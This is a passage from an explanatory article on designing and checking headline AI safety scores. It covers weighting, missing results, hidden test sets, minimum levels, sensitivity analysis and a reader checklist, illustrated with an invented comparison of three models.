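The component results need enough detail to identify what they measure. Reuel and colleagues give each result a path through five levels: the family of benchmarks, the composite it belongs to, the benchmark, the subset of questions and the metric. For instance, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH refers to accuracy on one subset of a version called MATH-500. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends more generally that evaluators give enough information for people to understand results, trust them and use them responsibly.

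Missing results are the main difficulty. Lin and Lin's collection contained only about 10% of the possible scores. If a leaderboard averages whatever results a developer has published, the developer in effect chooses the components of its own score. Trialists have rules for patients who drop out, and a leaderboard needs a rule for missing results, such as leaving incomplete models unranked or running the missing tests itself.

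Independent testing also matters. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks in their data had scores from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Different settings caused some of these differences, but a reader who sees only one report cannot notice them.

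### Training towards published weights

When weights are published, developers can see which component adds most to the score per point of improvement. Suppose refusals have 60% of the weight and honesty 40%, and a month's work could add either five points on refusals or six on honesty. The first would add 3.0 points to the headline score and the second 2.4, so a developer who cares about the ranking will choose refusals. With equal weights, the same developer would choose honesty (3.0 points against 2.5).

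Designing AI systems to score well is good if the weights reflect real harm and the tests measure it. Car makers design for published crash tests, and passengers may be safer as a result. It becomes a problem when developers have an easier way to raise the score, such as making a model refuse every request. The more valuable a high ranking becomes, the more developers will look for such shortcuts.

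Keeping the weights secret would make it harder for companies to optimize for the score, but it would also remove most of the score's accountability. The score's developers could change the weights after seeing the results without anyone knowing, and companies could not tell whether a low ranking reflected their model or someone's opinion of the company.

Weights are also hard to keep secret. If a score is a weighted average of two tests, and a model with results of 90 and 60 gets a headline score of 78, the first test must have a weight of 0.6. Anyone can solve for five weights in the same way using four models whose results differ enough. To hide the weights, the score's developers would also have to stop reporting component results, which is the trial safeguard that transfers best to safety scores.

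Hiding the questions is more promising. Developers who know the weights but not the questions can still decide what to improve, but they cannot train a model on the answers.

In July 2026 NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation, a US programme that runs volunteers' models on hidden test data in a sealed environment and scores them all in the same way. Its first three tasks are in image analysis, for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it is an example of the method but does not yet produce a safety score. According to NIST's road map (2026), the sealed environment is meant to reduce the risk that test data gets into training data.

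Outsiders cannot rerun hidden tests, so they have to trust whoever holds the questions. The holder can earn some of that trust by letting an independent auditor inspect the questions, publishing old questions when new ones replace them, and releasing a digital fingerprint of the question file in advance. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. Questions can also leak, because testing a proprietary model through its developer's service sends the questions to that developer.

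Hidden questions also don't stop a developer from making a model refuse more requests of every kind, so the hidden set has to include harmless requests, with enough weight that blanket refusal lowers the overall score. Fixed public weights with hidden questions still seem the best compromise, because people can see the weights, which they can reasonably dispute, and only the questions and their answers are hidden.

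### One number or none

Some evaluators would avoid a single score altogether. In a 2021 draft plan, NIST doubted that anyone could develop one meaningful measure for AI, given how many uses and properties matter. NIST's later *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* describes a planned instrument for measuring how well AI systems keep working in real settings. Its output is a tree with a summary at each branching point, rather than "a single real-valued score".

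The statistical case against a single number is strongest when models that do well on one component tend to do badly on another, because no average can then correlate strongly with every component. Two models with the same score may need quite different precautions, and a buyer who sees only the score will not know which precautions each model needs.

The opposing argument is that people will make a single number anyway. Lin and Lin produced one ranking from 148 benchmarks not designed to be combined, using scores that companies had published for their own purposes. A journalist or a purchasing department could do the same with less care, or quote whichever test a company advertises. All the policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed said people in their field need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical results.

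A clear takeaway can be written in words instead of given as a number. In response to those interviews, Reuel and colleagues wrote short plain-language notes on what each benchmark measures and its main caveat, without grades or rankings. The notes work well for understanding one result but help less with choosing one of nine models, because that choice requires weighing the components, whether or not anyone writes the weights down.

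A published score with fixed weights is better than a private average with unknown weights, provided the component results appear next to the score. But when two components conflict as sharply as refusal and over-refusal do, publishing a separate number for each would show which kind of failure each model is prone to, and would take little extra time to read.

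## Building or checking a headline safety score, step by step

A builder can arrange the safeguards that suit AI safety scores into eight steps. Several of the methods come from the OECD's handbook on indices that rank countries. An invented example can illustrate the steps but can't show how well they work.

Suppose a group of universities wants to license one AI model as a student assistant. Staff run four tests on three models and get these scores out of 100.

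| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests | Honesty | Agent safety | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 76.5 |
| B | 88 | 90 | 72 | 74 | 81.0 |
| C | 90 | 78 | 84 | 70 | 80.5 |

### Step 1: State the decision

The universities first write down the score's purpose, which is to choose an assistant that answers students' questions and carries out tasks such as booking rooms. This narrows the choice of tests. Over-refusal matters because chemistry and history students ask many harmless questions that sound alarming, and agent safety matters because the assistant will act on students' behalf.

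Defining the concept and choosing the indicators may take up to two-thirds of the builders' time, according to the European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*.

A clear purpose also helps separate efforts from results. The OECD warns against mixing research spending with the number of new products in an index of innovation performance, because spending is only an input. A developer's published safety policy is likewise an input. A score for choosing a model should include only results, meaning how the model behaves.

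### Step 2: Choose the components and their scale

Every component has to point the same way. Model A refused 40% of the harmless requests, so it gets 60 for answering them.

All four results are percentages, and the OECD notes that components already on a common standard may need no rescaling. Rescaling them anyway can change which model ranks first. Min-max scaling, which gives the best model on each test 1 and the worst 0, reverses the original order, with equal-weight averages of 0.50 for A, 0.46 for C and 0.39 for B. A one-point gain in refusing harmful requests now raises the average as much as a 3.75-point gain in answering harmless ones.

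Builders also need a rule for missing results. The European Commission suggests having data for at least 65% of the countries on each indicator and at least 65% of the indicators in each country. Even then, the gaps may not be random. In the OECD's example, rich households are less likely to report their income, and the OECD says no statistical test can detect this kind of gap. AI developers may also leave out poor results, so running the missing tests is safer than estimating the scores.

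### Step 3: Remove duplicates

Suppose the universities had included several refusal tests that all gave the same results. Under equal weights, B and C tie at 82.4 with one extra test, C leads with two, and A leads with three. Three extra tests raise the share of the score that measures refusing harmful requests from 25% to 57%, even though the tests are still weighted equally.

A high correlation between two tests is a reason to check for duplication, but does not prove it. The OECD describes two measures of firms' readiness for online business, the share using the internet and the share with a website, which had a correlation of 0.88. It makes sense to count them separately only if they measure different things that matter. If two tests measure the same thing, the builder can average them and give the average a single weight. This keeps the data from both, as does Lin and Lin's method of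 reducing the weight of similar benchmarks.

The European Commission also suggests checking how each component correlates with the finished score. A component with a correlation above 0.95 dominates the score. One between −0.3 and 0.3 has too little influence, and one below −0.3 tends to fall as the score rises. An over-refusal test could easily fall below −0.3 if the other tests mostly reward refusal. The builder should then give it more weight or report it separately rather than drop it. These checks need results from many more than three models.

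### Step 4: Get weights from people who have not seen the results

The universities now ask a panel how bad each kind of failure would be, using one of the survey methods from clinical trials. The staff who ran the tests do not show the panel the results. Publishing the members' names and interests lets readers check for links to AI companies.

If panel members divide a fixed number of points among the components, the OECD advises using no more than 10 to 12 components. It prefers panel members with a broad view of the subject, such as biodiversity experts rather than bird experts for a biodiversity index. It also warns that people may give extra weight to problems they think others have neglected, even if those problems are not the most harmful.

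Suppose the students on the panel choose equal weights, the security staff put half the weight on refusing harmful requests, and the teaching staff put 40% on honesty. The weights are in the same order as the tests.

| Group | Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 76.5 | **81.0** | 80.5 |
| Security staff | 0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | **84.0** | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| Teaching staff | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 75.2 | 79.2 | **81.2** |

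Each group's weights put a different model first. Subtracting C's score from B's shows what a disagreement about those two models comes down to:

B − C = −2w₁ + 12w₂ − 12w₃ + 4w₄

B therefore beats C exactly when

12w₂ + 4w₄ > 2w₁ + 12w₃

B is 12 points better at answering harmless requests and 4 points better on agent safety. C is 12 points better on honesty and 2 points better at refusing harmful requests. If agent safety has half the weight of refusing harmful requests, the differences on those two measures cancel out (4w₄ = 2w₁). B then scores higher if answering harmless requests has more weight than honesty, and C scores higher if it has less. The panel can discuss which of the two matters more without knowing which model the answer would help.

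The universities must also decide in advance how to combine the groups' views. Averaging the three sets of weights gives about 0.32, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.22. With these averages, C scores 81.8, B 80.8 and A 78.6.

One method in the OECD's handbook, called "benefit of the doubt", would avoid the disagreement by giving each competitor the weights that suit it best. In the handbook's example, an index of countries' technology, Finland, the United States and Sweden all get the top score. A, B and C would too, since each leads under some set of weights, so the method would not help the universities choose.

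### Step 5: Set minimum levels

A minimum level stops strong results from making up for a serious weakness, which a weighted average allows.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose *EmbodiedGovBench*, a benchmark for whether robots stay within their permissions and under human control. They write that bad events should be "penalized, not averaged away", but their overall score is a weighted average. In their worked example, a robot opens a cabinet without permission and scores 0.58 out of 1 on the relevant part of the benchmark, which has 25% of the weight. A robot with that score and full marks on everything else would still get about 0.90 overall.

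If the panel requires at least 70 on every test, A is removed because it scored 60 on answering harmless requests, even though it came first under the security staff's weights. C stays in with exactly 70 on agent safety and wins under the averaged weights. A minimum of 71 would remove C and make B the winner, and a minimum of 73 would remove every model.

It makes sense to set different minimums for different tests, because some failures are worse than others. But the minimums can also decide the winner, since requiring 95 for refusing harmful requests and 60 on everything else would leave only A. As with weights, the panel should therefore set the minimums before seeing results and give a reason for each. A minimum is easier to defend if it is based on something other than the scores, such as the failure rate that the universities already accept from their existing software.

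Chance matters most for models near the minimum. If the agent-safety test has 200 tasks, C's result of 70 has a standard error of about 3.2 points. A model that would behave safely on 72% of such tasks in the long run would fail the minimum about a quarter of the time, and one at 67% would pass about a fifth of the time.

The universities could be stricter and require 95% confidence that a model's true level is above 70. C would then fail. B would need about 330 tasks to pass with its 74 on agent safety, and about 1,400 questions to pass with its 72 on honesty. An unsafe model would be less likely to pass, but testing would be more expensive and some models that are good enough would fail.

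### Step 6: Publish the rule before the next model comes out

The universities then give the complete rule to a registry or another third party that records the date. As well as the weights and minimum levels, the rule has to include:

- the version of each test, who or what grades the answers, and how many times each model takes the test
- the scaling and the type of average
- the treatment of missing results
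- the condition for replacing a saturated test
- the alternative weights and methods that the universities will also report

The last item stops them from running many checks and publishing only the ones that support the main result.

The universities can still use the rule to choose among A, B and C, but they should say that it was written after those models were tested. The next model to come out will be the first with a fully prespecified score.

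### Step 7: Report the components, the uncertainty and the effect of the weights

Readers need the result on every test, with enough detail to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the public results they examined omitted at least one basic setting needed for this, such as how much randomness the model was allowed in its answers. Qin and colleagues add that a score should always appear with a list of the tests the system took. A system that cannot take a test should count as untested on it, not as passing or failing.

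The headline score also needs a margin of error. Suppose the agent-safety test has 200 tasks and each of the other tests has 500 questions. Under the averaged weights, C leads B by 1.0 point, with a standard error of about 1.4. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.8 to 3.8, so B could be ahead. Nearly half of the random error comes from the agent-safety test, so adding tasks there would reduce the error most.

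That interval treats the weights as certain. Weight sensitivity analysis shows what happens when they change, and there are several ways to do it:

- **Compare a few named sets.** Qin and colleagues recommend at least three and ask evaluators to point out any changes in rank. The three groups' weights would do.
- **Find the tipping point.** Starting from equal weights, moving just over two percentage points of weight from answering harmless requests to honesty puts C ahead of B.
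- **Set a range.** If every weight is between 20% and 30%, B or C can lead but A cannot.
- **Draw random weights.** Sha and Zhao did this for a capability leaderboard. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, B leads in 45% of cases, C in 34% and A in 21%.

Many of the randomly drawn sets put most of the weight on one test, and few people would choose them, so the 45% figure for B is not the probability that B is the safest model. Drawing weights from within the range of the panel's views gives a more useful answer.

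Other choices can matter as much as the weights. The table starts from the plain average and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 81.0 | 80.5 | B |
| Use a geometric mean | 75.4 | 80.6 | 80.2 | B |
| Drop refusing harmful requests | 70.0 | 78.7 | 77.3 | B |
| Drop answering harmless requests | 82.0 | 78.0 | 81.3 | A |
| Drop honesty | 78.7 | 84.0 | 79.3 | B |
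| Drop agent safety | 75.3 | 83.3 | 84.0 | C |
| Use min-max scaling (out of 100) | 50.0 | 38.6 | 46.3 | A |

The OECD recommends varying all such choices together, thousands of times, because they can interact. The builder then reports each competitor's range of ranks and the average number of places they move. With equal weights, South Korea came fifth in the handbook's technology index under an ordinary average and sixteenth under a geometric mean. It came ninth under a method that compares countries in pairs and counts the indicators on which each one does better. That method cannot separate A, B and C under equal weights, because each model beats each of the others on exactly two tests.

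The European Commission offers software, the COIN Tool, that carries out many of the handbook's recommendations, but a spreadsheet is enough for three models and four tests.

### Step 8: Score old models under both versions when the rule changes

Suppose the universities later switch to a harder agent-safety test, on which A scores 58, B 50 and C 56. A new model, D, scores 94, 88 and 80 on the three tests that stay the same. It gets 78 on the old agent-safety test and 62 on the new one. With equal weights, the two versions of the score are:

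| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| B | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| C | 80.5 | 77.0 |
| D | 85.0 | 81.0 |

D is four points ahead of B in version 1 and six points ahead in version 2. But B's old score and D's new one are both 81.0, so someone who compared them would wrongly conclude that nothing had improved. The new version also puts C ahead of B, although neither model has changed.

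The universities have to run the new test on the old models to make the scores comparable. Subtracting a fixed amount from the old scores would not work, because the new test lowers some models' scores by 3.5 points and others' by up to 6. A model that its developer has withdrawn should stay in the version 1 ranking only. The universities also need a new minimum level for agent safety, since all four models score below 70 on the harder test. The panel should set that minimum before seeing those results.

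A builder may have to recalculate earlier scores even when the tests stay the same. The OECD notes that this is necessary with min-max scaling if new data change the minimum or maximum. It also suggests keeping weights constant to track change over time, but updating them when the aim is to set priorities. A builder who wants to do both can publish two series, one with fixed weights and one with current weights.

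### A checklist for readers

Each of these signs is a good reason to look at the component results before relying on a published score, though none of them proves that the score is misleading.

| Visible sign | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| The page does not say who should use the score or for what decision | Nobody can judge whether the weights suit the purpose |
| A model that refused every request would score well | Over-refusal has too little weight |
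| Several tests have similar descriptions and rank models alike | The score counts the same behaviour more than once |
| Adding or removing one model changes the other models' scores | The scaling depends on which models are in the table |
| The weights have no named source and no reason | Someone may have chosen them to suit a particular model |
| The rule and the results have the same date, with no earlier record | The weights may be post hoc |
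| The leading model does very badly on one test | There is no minimum level, or it is too low |
| A minimum level is just below the winner's result | Someone may have set the limit after seeing the results |
| Some models have no result on some tests | Developers may have left out their worst results |
| The page gives one number per model, without components or a margin of error | Readers cannot see weaknesses or tell a real lead from chance |
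| The page reports only one set of weights | The ranking may depend on a small change in them |
| A new version comes without new scores for old models | A change in the tests may look like a change in safety |
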